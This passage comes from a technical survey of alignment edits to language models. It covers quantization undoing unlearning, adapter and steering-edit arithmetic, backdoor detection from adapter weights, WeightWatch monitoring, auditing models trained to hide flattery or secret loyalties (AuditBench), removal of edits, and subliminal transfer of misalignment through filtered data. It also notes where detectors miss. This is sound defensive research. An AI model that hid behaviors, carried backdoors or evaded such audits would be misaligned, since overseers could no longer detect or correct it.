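| GA + GDR | 0.7 | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 | 1.70 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.9 | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 | 1.62 |
| LUNAR | 2.1 | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 | 2.60 |
| SURE + NPO | 2.8 | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 0.82 |
| FOM-UL | 5.6 | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 1.20 |

LUNAR had about three times as many crossings as GA + GDR, but quantization undid more of its forgetting. SURE had half as many crossings as FOM-UL, and quantization undid less of its forgetting. Unlike in the 2024 study, most of the rise had already happened by 8 bits, where the grid is 16 times finer than at 4 bits.

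### The sharp-minimum account

If the average change survives, something else has to explain why the old behavior returns. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, propose that the forgetting works only in a narrow region around the exact weights that training found. Rounding moves nearly every weight, including those that unlearning left alone. If e is the full set of rounding errors, the training loss L changes to approximately

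L(W + e) ≈ L(W) + gᵀe + ½eᵀHe

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. For a weight displaced by 0.03, the last term is 0.045 if the curvature is 100, but 4.5 if it is 10,000.

In the first example, the typical rounding error at 4 bits is 0.036, or 12 times the edit of 0.003. At 8 bits it is 0.0023, which is smaller than the edit. The curvature term grows with the square of the error, so it is 256 times as large at 4 bits as at 8. This would explain why forgetting often survives quantization to 8 bits but not to 4. Wang and colleagues plotted the losses around an unlearned model and found that the loss for forgetting curved much more sharply than the loss for retaining other knowledge.

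They then simulated rounding in the most sensitive rows of the weight matrices during unlearning, so that the forgetting would survive rounding. For GA + KLR on the books, this reduced the 4-bit copying score from 75.6 to 6.2. The score for related knowledge that the model should keep was 32.2, close to the 33.7 of the ordinary unlearned model before rounding. The scores for the untreated models are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so the study does not independently confirm the 2024 finding.

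The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns training signals into weight updates, also matters. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran NPO with several optimizers that produced similar forgetting before rounding. After 4-bit GPTQ, models trained with standard Adam recovered much more of the forgotten material than those trained with a version that keeps only the sign of each update. Lang and colleagues attribute this to sign-only training reaching flatter regions of the loss, where rounding disturbs the model less. But sign-only updates may also have produced larger weight changes.

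The sharp-minimum explanation fits these results better than the idea that rounding simply erases the weight change, though no experiment here varies the sharpness while holding the size of the change fixed. A direct test would add random noise, as large as the rounding error, to the unrounded weights. The noise would not erase the change, so if the forgotten text still returned, the quantization grid could not be the cause.

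### How the placements compare

Quantization is most likely to damage a change that is spread thinly over all the weights, particularly if the change was fitted closely to their exact values. Its many small parts may not add up strongly in any one direction, and none of them is stored separately at higher precision.

A merged adapter also changes every weight in its matrix, but in a coordinated pattern. A rank-1 update that moves each entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix up or down by 0.003 has a singular value of 12.3. With a quantization step of 0.125, the noise from weights crossing rounding boundaries would have a largest singular value of only about 2.4.

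Embedded steering has the same advantage. Suppose a developer removes one direction from a matrix with 4,096 outputs, where a typical weight is 0.02 and the largest in each group is 0.05. At 4 bits, the rounding step is 0.00625. Removing the direction changes a typical weight by 0.02/64, or about 0.0003, so only about 5% of the weights move to a new grid point. Yet the rounded matrix's output along the removed direction has only about 9% of its original strength. That remainder is rounding noise, which does not respond to the same inputs as the original weights did.

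Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues tested merged adapters on Llama 2 7B in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026). They expected LoRA's higher learning rates to make the merged change large enough to survive quantization, but they did not measure its size. The table shows their results for the books, with NPO + GDR as the unlearning method.

| Training | Copying, unrounded | Copying, 4 bits | Knowledge to keep, unrounded | Knowledge to keep, 4 bits |
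|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54.6 | 41.2 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| Merged LoRA | 22.7 | 20.3 | 59.7 | 58.1 |

The models trained with LoRA forgot more and lost less of their other knowledge than the fully fine-tuned models. But the fully fine-tuned models recovered hardly any forgotten text, so the experiment does not show that LoRA prevents such text from returning. Across all methods and both sets of texts, 4-bit rounding raised the fully fine-tuned models' forgetting scores by at most 1.4 points. On the news articles, several of the unlearned models had forgotten little even before rounding.

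A separate adapter can stay at 16 bits while the model beneath it uses 4. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained adapters this way on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make the model forget facts about fictional authors. Four of the methods they tested reduced accuracy on those facts to between 0.8% and 3.7%. When they simulated rounding the adapters to 4 bits as well, accuracy rose to between 5.1% and 26.2%. Merging the adapters into the model and then rounding the whole model did not restore the forgotten answers.

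The simulated results should be read with caution, because the 8-bit version gave a score of zero even for methods that had never made the model forget. Khan and Sohel's proposed remedy, which includes simulated rounding in training, kept accuracy on the forgotten facts at 4.4%. But it also reduced accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep to 4.5%, compared with about 52% under ordinary gradient ascent.

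These adapters were trained on a model already quantized to 4 bits. If a developer trains an adapter on a 16-bit model and quantizes the model afterwards, the adapter's weights stay the same but the layers around it change. Training the adapter on the quantized model avoids that mismatch.

Bias terms normally aren't rounded to 4 bits either. The methods above replace Wh + b with Q(W)h + b, which leaves b at its original precision. Rounding the biases would save almost no memory, since a full set would make up only 0.017% of Llama 3 8B's parameters. Tools can differ, so a developer should check the format of the biases in the quantized file. Mishra and Mehreen describe leaving the embeddings unrounded as standard practice, which would preserve an offset stored in the embedding matrix.

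Quantizing a model's weights doesn't change an activation offset that the serving software adds, unless someone also rounds the file that stores the offset. The offset's effect can still change, as it can after fine-tuning, because rounding alters the weight matrices that multiply it. A developer who chose the offset's strength on the 16-bit model should therefore test it again on the quantized model.

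## Reading what a change does from its parameters

An inspector who receives a changed model may have its parameters but not its training data. Testing the model on prompts will miss any behavior that appears only in situations the inspector didn't think to test. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what a change does from the changed parameters. Some methods never run the model, while others use the parameters to decide what to look for as it runs.

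### Comparing a vector with the vocabulary

The simplest way to interpret an offset uses the model's final scoring matrix, which has one row u for every token in the vocabulary. The model scores a token by multiplying its row with the residual stream, so adding an offset s raises the scores of tokens whose rows point in a similar direction. The logit lens applies this final matrix to vectors from earlier layers. For an offset, it ranks the tokens by cosine:

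c = (s·u) / (‖s‖‖u‖)

Sinii and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to group the 50 tokens closest to each of their trained vectors by theme. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, the vector at layer 30 was closest to linking words in several languages, such as "because", "therefore" and "however". The vector at layer 17 was close to words about checking, such as "correctness" and "confirmation". At layer 2, the closest tokens were programming terms such as "ComponentFixture" and names such as "Antonio" and "Switzerland".

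Sinii and colleagues suggest that the model draws on similarities between code and mathematical notation, and that the names reflect the characters and places in word problems. But the lens may be unreliable at layer 2. A vector added there passes through about 30 more layers before it reaches the final matrix, and the team acknowledges that later layers may transform it. The result for layer 30 is easier to believe because little computation remains after it.

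The lens also produces a list for any vector, even a meaningless one. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. If their rows pointed in random directions, a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the closest token, more than four times the typical cosine between random directions. A language model asked to group 50 tokens will probably find some themes. An inspector should therefore repeat the procedure with random vectors and then test whether the model behaves as the themes suggest.

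### One adapter, many possible files

A LoRA file stores two matrices, B and A, but only their product changes the model. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same update. At rank 1, G is just a number. The pair B = (0, 1) and A = (1, 0) gives the same update as B = (0, 2) and A = (0.5, 0). A program that compares the stored numbers directly could treat two identical edits as unrelated.

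Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove most of this ambiguity in two steps. They first apply a QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as a product of perpendicular columns of length 1 (Q) and a small square matrix (R). With B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, the update becomes

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

They then take the singular value decomposition of the r × r matrix in the middle and multiply its singular vectors by Q_B and Q_A. The result is the decomposition of the whole update, and it depends only on the product BA. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this takes about 2 million operations, compared with 268 million just to multiply B by A.

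Two small ambiguities remain. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves a piece σuvᵀ unchanged, so the software needs a rule for choosing the sign. If two pieces have equal singular values, their directions are also not unique.

Putting adapters in a standard form makes them comparable but doesn't show what each one does. Han and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict an adapter's properties from its standard form. For Llama-3.2-3B adapters trained on easy science questions, it predicted test accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 1.29 points for a simple network given the raw B and A matrices.

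The method was much worse at identifying which emotions appeared in a language adapter's training text than at predicting how well the adapter would do on a known test from its weights. It scored 61% at identifying emotions, on a measure where guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. It scored 90% at identifying facial attributes for image-generator adapters trained on photographs of faces.

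### Detecting backdoored adapters

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the prompt. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find the behavior by testing. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for it in the weight update instead, in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They expect a backdoor to concentrate the update in fewer directions than ordinary training does, because it links one trigger to one response.

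Their detector examines the adapter's updates to the four attention matrices of one layer. For each update it computes the largest singular value, the overall size, how evenly the singular values are spread, and whether a few entries are unusually large. It also computes the share of the largest singular value:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

An update with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has E = 0.8, while one with values of 4, 3 and 3 has E = 0.4. The five measurements for each of the four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter.

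The team fitted a separate classifier for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. They then tested each classifier on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters. None of the classifiers made a mistake.

This result is weak evidence about adapters trained in other ways, because the test adapters had the same two triggers, rank and edited layer as the ones used to fit the classifier. Even for adapters of this kind, 50 correct out of 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The choice of layer also made a large difference. A combined measure of how separable the two kinds were, from 0 to 1, was 0.79 at layer 21 but 0.07 at layer 9. The team also assumes that nobody designed the backdoor to evade the detector.

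In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) varied the model and the rank. The adapters turned a model into a classifier that flags attempts to hijack another model's instructions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one statistic, how much the size of the update varies across weight matrices, separated all the clean adapters from all the backdoored ones. Unlike the 100% result above, this result comes from the same 34 adapters that Lelle used to calibrate the detector.

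The statistic did not carry over to other models. Lelle measured how often a backdoored adapter ranks above a clean one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.65 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The score was 0.56 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. There, the average size of the update separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly, but the test included only six adapters.

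At ranks 8 and 32, the statistic still separated clean adapters from backdoored ones, but the cutoff chosen at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose a cutoff to match, but setting that cutoff requires training a collection of clean and backdoored adapters for each combination of model and rank.

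Lelle also tested a detector that runs each adapter on a set of phrases and checks for unusual responses. It worked on the other models without recalibration, but it missed 13% to 17% of the backdoored adapters in the original collection when none of the phrases resembled the trigger.

A weight-based detector can flag a backdoored adapter without revealing what the backdoor does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their backdoored adapters to output "HACKED", then applied the logit lens to the strongest direction of the update in Llama. When 5% of the training examples contained the backdoor, a token related to "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average. When only 1% did, the top 20 tokens usually included no related token, though the detector still flagged these adapters.

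### Monitoring the main directions of a weight difference

An inspector who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the changed model, whatever method produced the change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the singular value decomposition of this difference, ΔW, to find directions worth monitoring. Its method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest output directions from the attention output matrix and the 20 strongest from the down-projection matrix in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

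As the model runs, the software computes the cosine between each token's activations and each direction. It records the lowest and highest cosines seen so far for each direction, flags any request with a cosine outside this range, and then widens the range to include it. For example, suppose ordinary text has produced cosines between −0.3 and 0.5 with the direction (0, 1). An activation of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8, so the software flags the request.

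False alarms become rarer with use. If a direction has already been measured on n − 1 ordinary requests, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about

2t/n

For 1,280 directions and a million requests, this is 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on backdoored models, using ordinary conversations to set the ranges. The table compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for three kinds of trigger, showing the share of triggered requests that the software flagged before the model began its answer and by the time it finished.

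| Trigger | LoRA, before answer (%) | LoRA, by end (%) | Full fine-tuning, before answer (%) | Full fine-tuning, by end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A combination of triggers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several alternative triggers | 27.3 | 66.7 | 93.1 | 93.3 |

False alarms stayed below 1% in every case. Zhong and Raghunathan summarize their results as 93% to 100% detection by the end of the answer, but the rate was 66.7% for the LoRA with several alternative triggers. They attribute the lower rate to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. A version with other trigger words gave much better results.

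The table contains no evidence that full fine-tuning makes a backdoor harder to detect. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the adapters came from an earlier benchmark, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan trained the other models themselves.

Detection was less reliable for models trained to forget a subject. The method flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about the forgotten material, depending on how the developers had removed it.

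The same directions can help audit a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest, and asked GPT-5.1 to describe what they had in common. GPT-5.1 mentioned emoji in its descriptions of 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

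This kind of audit can find only what appears in the conversations, so it misses a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. If the descriptions don't mention a topic, that is also only weak evidence that the training data didn't include it. About 2% to 4% of OLMo's public training data concerns politics, but none of the descriptions for OLMo mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political material may not have changed the model's behavior.

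The method would recover the edited direction exactly for embedded steering, because d (or −d) is the only output direction of the weight difference. The inspector would still have to find out what d represents. The method would find nothing for a bias edit or an activation offset, but the inspector already has the vector in those cases and can monitor it directly.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

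Another approach is to have the changed model explain the change in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a separate adapter that can be attached to a changed model. The adapter is meant to make the model answer questions about how its weights differ from the original. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning.

The training requires many changes whose effects are already known. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a certain code. One adapter made the model mention basketball in an answer about language models, but only after a code starting with 432. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these changes and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?"

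Another model rated how well each answer matched the true topic, from 1 to 5. In Qwen3-4B, answers given with the describing adapter scored 4.76. Without that adapter, the changed model's answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Including the secret code in the 20 questions worked about as well as the describing adapter, but an inspector would not normally know the code.

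The describing adapter also worked on changes of higher rank, although it had learned only from rank-1 examples. It still did well on changes to all the parameters of Gemma3-4B, but did noticeably worse on such changes to Qwen3-4B. It scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code.

The describing adapter trained on hidden topics did not transfer to a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained a second describing adapter on models that had learned about a news event, with the headline as the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, this second adapter scored 4.22 on new examples of that task but only 1.22 on hidden topics. The adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news task. An inspector who doesn't know what kind of change to expect could therefore get a confident but wrong description.

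The method also failed to find the triggers. When the team trained it to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a trigger may be inherently harder to recover, because the model only has to recognize the code, not produce it. This is a serious gap for inspecting alignment edits, since an inspector has to know when an edit acts as well as what it does.

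*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require knowing the trigger. The auditor fine-tunes the model on examples of a suspected behavior, training only 3% to 25% of an adapter's parameters. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this revealed whether the behavior was already present, even when ordinary tests did not. However, the auditor has to suspect the behavior in advance, and the team has not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

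### Identifying an adapter and recovering its content

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, measured how much of an adapter's content an inspector can recover. Developers can convert a skill document, which gives a model written instructions for a type of task, into an adapter. The team tried to reconstruct the document from the adapter.

Adapters for different skills were very similar. The average cosine similarity between the updates for two skills was 0.88, and only about 12% of an update's energy (its squared size) was specific to its skill. A trained program used this skill-specific part to pick the right document from a list of 237 for all 37 test adapters.

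Choosing one item from a list of 237 takes about 8 bits of information, far less than a document of several hundred words contains. When Swadha and colleagues tried to write the document from the weights alone, their output contained 22% of the original's key instructions. Retrieving the most similar document from the training set gave 27%. Attaching the adapter to its model and training that model to write the document gave 39% to 44%.

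The team also repeated each test with the wrong adapter. One program that read only the weights recovered 22.7% of the instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so it had evidently learned to write plausible instructions for any adapter. Without this control, an inspector could mistake a generic description for a successful reading.

The best results came from adapters that had learned to reproduce their document. The trained writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions from adapters trained on examples of the desired behavior, which is how developers normally train adapters. Most alignment edits are of this harder kind.

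### Traces of narrow training

Training a model on a single subject can leave a trace in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models, some trained by the team and others by other researchers. Some had learned false facts and others gave bad advice. The team ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text, then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across samples for each of the first five token positions.

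To interpret this average, they inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word and recorded which words the model produced. They also added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the first method produced words including "stocks" and "investments". With the average added to its activations, the model recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

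The team then gave this information to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. The agent with the information also got the details mostly right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

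Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can improve its predictions by favoring cakes whatever the prompt. This would be close to adding a constant offset, which may also be why the rank-64 adapters of Wang and colleagues shifted the activations along nearly a single line.

To test the explanation, the team replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models. Predictions of unrelated text improved in two of them, so the trace had been making those two models worse at predicting text outside the training subject.

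Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. One unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Broad training to follow instructions left little or no trace. Training an alignment edit on varied data, which should reduce its side effects, would therefore also make the edit harder to identify by this method.

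### Whether a smaller update is easier to understand

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models with updates of the same rank differed greatly in how easy they were to audit, which suggests that the size of an update doesn't determine how easy it is to understand. They used rank-64 adapters to give Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, and then trained the models not to admit to the behavior. They varied the method for each step, producing 56 models.

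A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right 51.3% of the time for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents that described the behavior, and 22.2% of the time for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received a stronger form of training against confession. Both figures are averages over all the tools the agent could use.

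The most successful tools worked through prompting. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% when a helper model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that examined activations sometimes helped, but the logit lens gave little benefit for any group. None of the tools compared the model's weights with the original's, so the benchmark doesn't test methods like WeightWatch.

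Every model in these tests had an adapter, so AuditBench can't show whether full fine-tuning is harder to audit. In the nearest comparisons, Zhong and Raghunathan found no advantage for adapters, while Goel and colleagues found one in Qwen3-4B but little sign of one in Gemma3-4B. Goel and colleagues trained their method only on rank-1 adapters, so its weaker results on full-parameter changes in Qwen may reflect that training rather than a real difference in difficulty.

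A smaller update is easier to isolate. With a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix, the inspector can compute the adapter's strength, Ah, for every token in a million conversations and read the ones where it is largest. Such a complete search isn't possible with full fine-tuning. In the full safety fine-tuning that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured, the change was spread over more than 20 directions in most layers, so WeightWatch would examine only part of it.

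Isolating an update shows where it acts and how strongly, but its effect on behavior also depends on later layers. TinyLoRA showed that even a tiny update can have a large effect. On current evidence, an update's size matters less for understanding it than the data and method used to train it.

Having the original model may also matter more than having a small update. With both versions, an inspector can subtract one set of weights from the other, compare the activations or give both models the same tasks, whether the change came from an adapter or from full fine-tuning. An earlier version can sometimes replace the exact original. Minder and colleagues got similar results with a version from before the model's chat training.

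Swadha and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the adapters that their trained writers could barely read. An agent ran the original and adapted models on simulated household tasks, then wrote instructions based on how they differed. These instructions gave the original model 58% to 71% of the improvement that the adapter had. But when an adapter's behavior was easy to guess, an agent that had no access to the adapter did just as well by revising its instructions to improve the score. Instructions that reproduce a behavior are therefore good evidence of what an adapter contains only if the agent could not have worked out the behavior from the task.

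## Removing a change and confirming which version is running

A developer who has kept a copy of the original model can undo any change by restoring that copy. For Llama 3 8B, this means storing another 16 GB. Without the copy, the developer's options depend on where the change is stored. This matters, for example, when someone else made the edit and released only the edited model.

### Switching off an offset or a separate adapter

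An operator removes an activation offset or an unmerged adapter by stopping the serving software from applying it. The operator can also weaken either one by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1.

*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) contrasts removing separate parameters, which restores the original model exactly, with attempts to roll back ordinary fine-tuning. But most of its rollback attempts had no access to the original weights. Anyone who has those weights can also restore the model exactly, so the main advantage of separate parameters is that nobody has to keep a second copy of the weights.

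Switching off a change affects only the text the model processes afterwards. During a conversation, the server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and these still reflect the offset or adapter. Some servers also reuse the stored keys and values of a common opening prompt for many users. An operator therefore also has to clear this stored data.

A model runs somewhat slower when its adapter is kept separate. *Sol-H3* (2026) reports that, in tests on a video generator, merging the adapter cut the running time from about 26.3 to 24.8 seconds but also changed the numerical results.

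A bias edit overwrites stored numbers, but so few that a developer can easily save the old values and copy them back.

### Subtracting a merged adapter

In exact arithmetic, subtracting an adapter's update D from W + D returns W. Model files, however, usually store weights in a 16-bit format such as BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Merging therefore stores

W′ = Q(W + D)

where Q rounds each weight to the nearest value that the format can represent.

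This rounding can discard most of a small update. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained an adapter for NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of a rounding step. Because the original weights were already BF16 values, most of the small changes rounded back to them, and merging the adapter in BF16 altered only 2.6% of the adapted weights. The merged change was 34% as large as the trained update and had a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with it.

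Sandha and colleagues measured merging but not subtraction, though we can work out the effect of subtraction with arithmetic. If the representable values are evenly spaced, adding the update D and rounding moves a weight by a whole number of steps, and subtracting D and rounding moves it back by the same number. For example, suppose a format stores only whole numbers, a weight is 5 and its update is 0.7. Merging gives 5.7, which rounds to 6. Subtracting 0.7 from 6 gives 5.3, which rounds back to 5.

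The gaps between BF16 values grow with the size of the number. For example, adding 0.1 to a weight of 0.0003 gives 0.1003, but values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the file stores roughly 0.1001. Subtracting 0.1 then leaves 0.0001 instead of 0.0003. Subtraction should therefore restore nearly every weight after a small update, but leave an error where an update is much larger than the weight it changes.

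*Scale-QLoRA* (2026) measured such a residue in a 4-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 4-bit model stores short codes for its weights, along with scale factors that convert the codes back into numbers. The method changes only the scale factors, and merging the trained update altered 4.7% of their bytes. Subtracting that update left 0.61% of the scale bytes wrong. Subtracting the rounded change that the merge had made restored all 6.0 GB of the model exactly.

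A developer who merges an adapter should therefore save both the adapter and the difference between the two files. In this test the difference took up 1.7 GB. *Scale-QLoRA* also examined a merge that rounds the weights to new 4-bit codes. This merge changed 7.4% of the code bytes, and because many different weights round to the same code, nobody could recover the original model from the merged one.

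Rounding after the subtraction is essential. A developer might instead load the merged model and attach the same adapter at a strength of −1. In the Nemotron model, the merged weights contain only about 9% of the trained update along its own direction (0.34 × 0.26). Subtracting the whole update at run time would therefore leave about −91% of it, which is most of the opposite edit.

### Inverting embedded steering

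Embedded steering multiplies each matrix that writes to the residual stream by I + a ddᵀ to amplify a direction d, or by I − a ddᵀ to weaken it. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. To undo an amplification, the developer needs a number c for which the two operations cancel. Because d has length 1, dᵀd = 1 and

(I + c ddᵀ)(I + a ddᵀ) = I + (a + c + ac) ddᵀ

The last term disappears when c = −a/(1 + a), so the developer can undo the amplification by multiplying the edited matrix by

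I − (a/(1 + a)) ddᵀ

Replacing a with −a gives the inverse of a partial removal:

I + (a/(1 − a)) ddᵀ

Suppose d = (0, 1) and the bottom row of W is (3, 4). Amplifying with a = 0.5 changes that row to (4.5, 6), and the inverse multiplies it by 2/3, which restores (3, 4). Weakening with a = 0.5 gives (1.5, 2), and the inverse doubles it.

Complete removal (a = 1) can't be reversed from the edited matrix alone. The formula divides by zero, and the bottom row in the example becomes (0, 0) whatever it was before. The edit erases the row dᵀW, but a developer who saves this row beforehand can restore the original matrix by adding d(dᵀW) to the edited one. For Llama 3 8B, the saved rows for all the edited matrices would contain about 718,000 numbers, or 2.9 MB at 4 bytes each.

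Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely from the Llama models but used a separate strength for each layer in Qwen3 and SOLAR. Someone who knew the direction and strengths could reverse the Qwen3 and SOLAR edits in any layer where the strength was below 1.

Even then, the inverse would not restore every stored number, because it also acts on the rounding error in the edited file. After a partial removal, it multiplies the part of that error along d by 1/(1 − a), which is 10 when a = 0.9. In a matrix with 4,096 outputs, this would leave roughly 3% of the restored weights one rounding step from their original values. For an amplification of 0.5, it would leave about 0.1%. A developer who has saved dᵀW can avoid most of this error by calculating the original change and subtracting it, as with a merged adapter.

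### Removal after further training

Suppose an edit adds D to the original weights W, and later fine-tuning adds U. Subtracting D leaves W + U, but this is not the model that the same fine-tuning would have produced from W. Fine-tuning produced U while D was in place, so U may partly compensate for D.

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a certain request has a score of 4, and an edit lowers it to 1. Later training on data that contains refusals raises it back to 4. If the developer then removes the edit, the score rises to 7, and the model refuses more readily than it ever has.

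Inverting embedded steering adds another distortion, because it also multiplies the changes that later training made along d. If the steering was a partial removal with a = 0.9, inverting it makes those changes 10 times as large.

Glass and colleagues did not test removing their edits after fine-tuning. If their models had learned another way to refuse, undoing the edit would restore the original mechanism and leave the new one in place. It is safer to remove the edit before the later training or, if that training has already happened, to repeat it from the original weights.

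### Training the old behavior back

A developer who can't restore the old weights can try to bring back the old behavior with more training. Askin and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on models they had misaligned with rank-32 adapters. They merged each adapter into the weights, attached a new one and trained it on 4,100 good answers. Each training set covered one of three topics (medicine, finance or sports) and one of four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing.

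Most of these training sets reduced the share of misaligned answers to nearly zero on 240 prompts about many topics. The good answers did not have to match the topic or task that caused the misalignment. The results were similar in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Training a second adapter to undo the first one's effect restores behavior on the tested prompts but doesn't restore the original weights. If the second adapter is merged too, each adapted matrix contains both updates and can differ from the original in up to 64 directions instead of 32. Later training could weaken the second update, and prompts outside the test might still trigger the old misbehavior.

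Askin and colleagues suggest that the models were so easy to realign because they had received extensive safety training before the team misaligned them. A less established behavior, such as a particular style of answer, might be harder to restore.

Subtracting a vector from the activations worked less well in a related test. The team trained a small model from scratch on artificial tasks with two valid answers, and labeled one answer misaligned. Adding a vector to the aligned model cut its aligned answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting the vector from the misaligned model raised its aligned answers only from 55% to 64%.

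### Models trained on a changed model's outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, generated. If the teacher had an offset when it generated the text, the student may have learned the offset from that text, and switching off the teacher's offset later does not change the student.

This can happen even when the text seems unrelated to the offset, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a vector to make a teacher model prefer a particular animal, and asked it for sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal, then used the numbers to train a student, a new copy of the same model, with a rank-8 adapter. The student also came to prefer the animal.

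The adapter had shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. When a teacher had received the preference through a prompt, replacing its student's activations along the learned direction with the original model's values removed more than half of the student's preference. Students learned even random vectors, but their preferences changed only if the vector could also steer the original model.

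Blank and colleagues found that preferences did not transfer when they trained all of the student's parameters, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found transfer in both cases across four models. They trained their vectors directly to produce the target answer, and used the greatest strength at which the teacher still gave valid number sequences. Their stronger signal may explain the difference, so full fine-tuning isn't a reliable way to block the transfer.

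Longer statements transferred more weakly than animal preferences. For example, students assigned a higher probability to "AI is superior to humans" after training, but it was still low.

A developer can sometimes recover the offset from the data. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the original model and trained a single vector to reproduce the teacher's number sequences. The trained vector was very similar to the teacher's, and when they added it to the model, the model's responses to neutral prompts showed the hidden preference. The test works best with the teacher's original model, because the patterns in the numbers are largely specific to that model.

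Behavior stored in a teacher's weights can spread in the same way. Askin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B students on answers from misaligned teachers, after removing the harmful answers. The students gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. When the teachers had answered only mathematics problems, the students' rate was 25.6%. Filtering the text may not stop the behavior from spreading, so developers need to record which changes are active whenever a model generates training data.

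### Checksums and signatures

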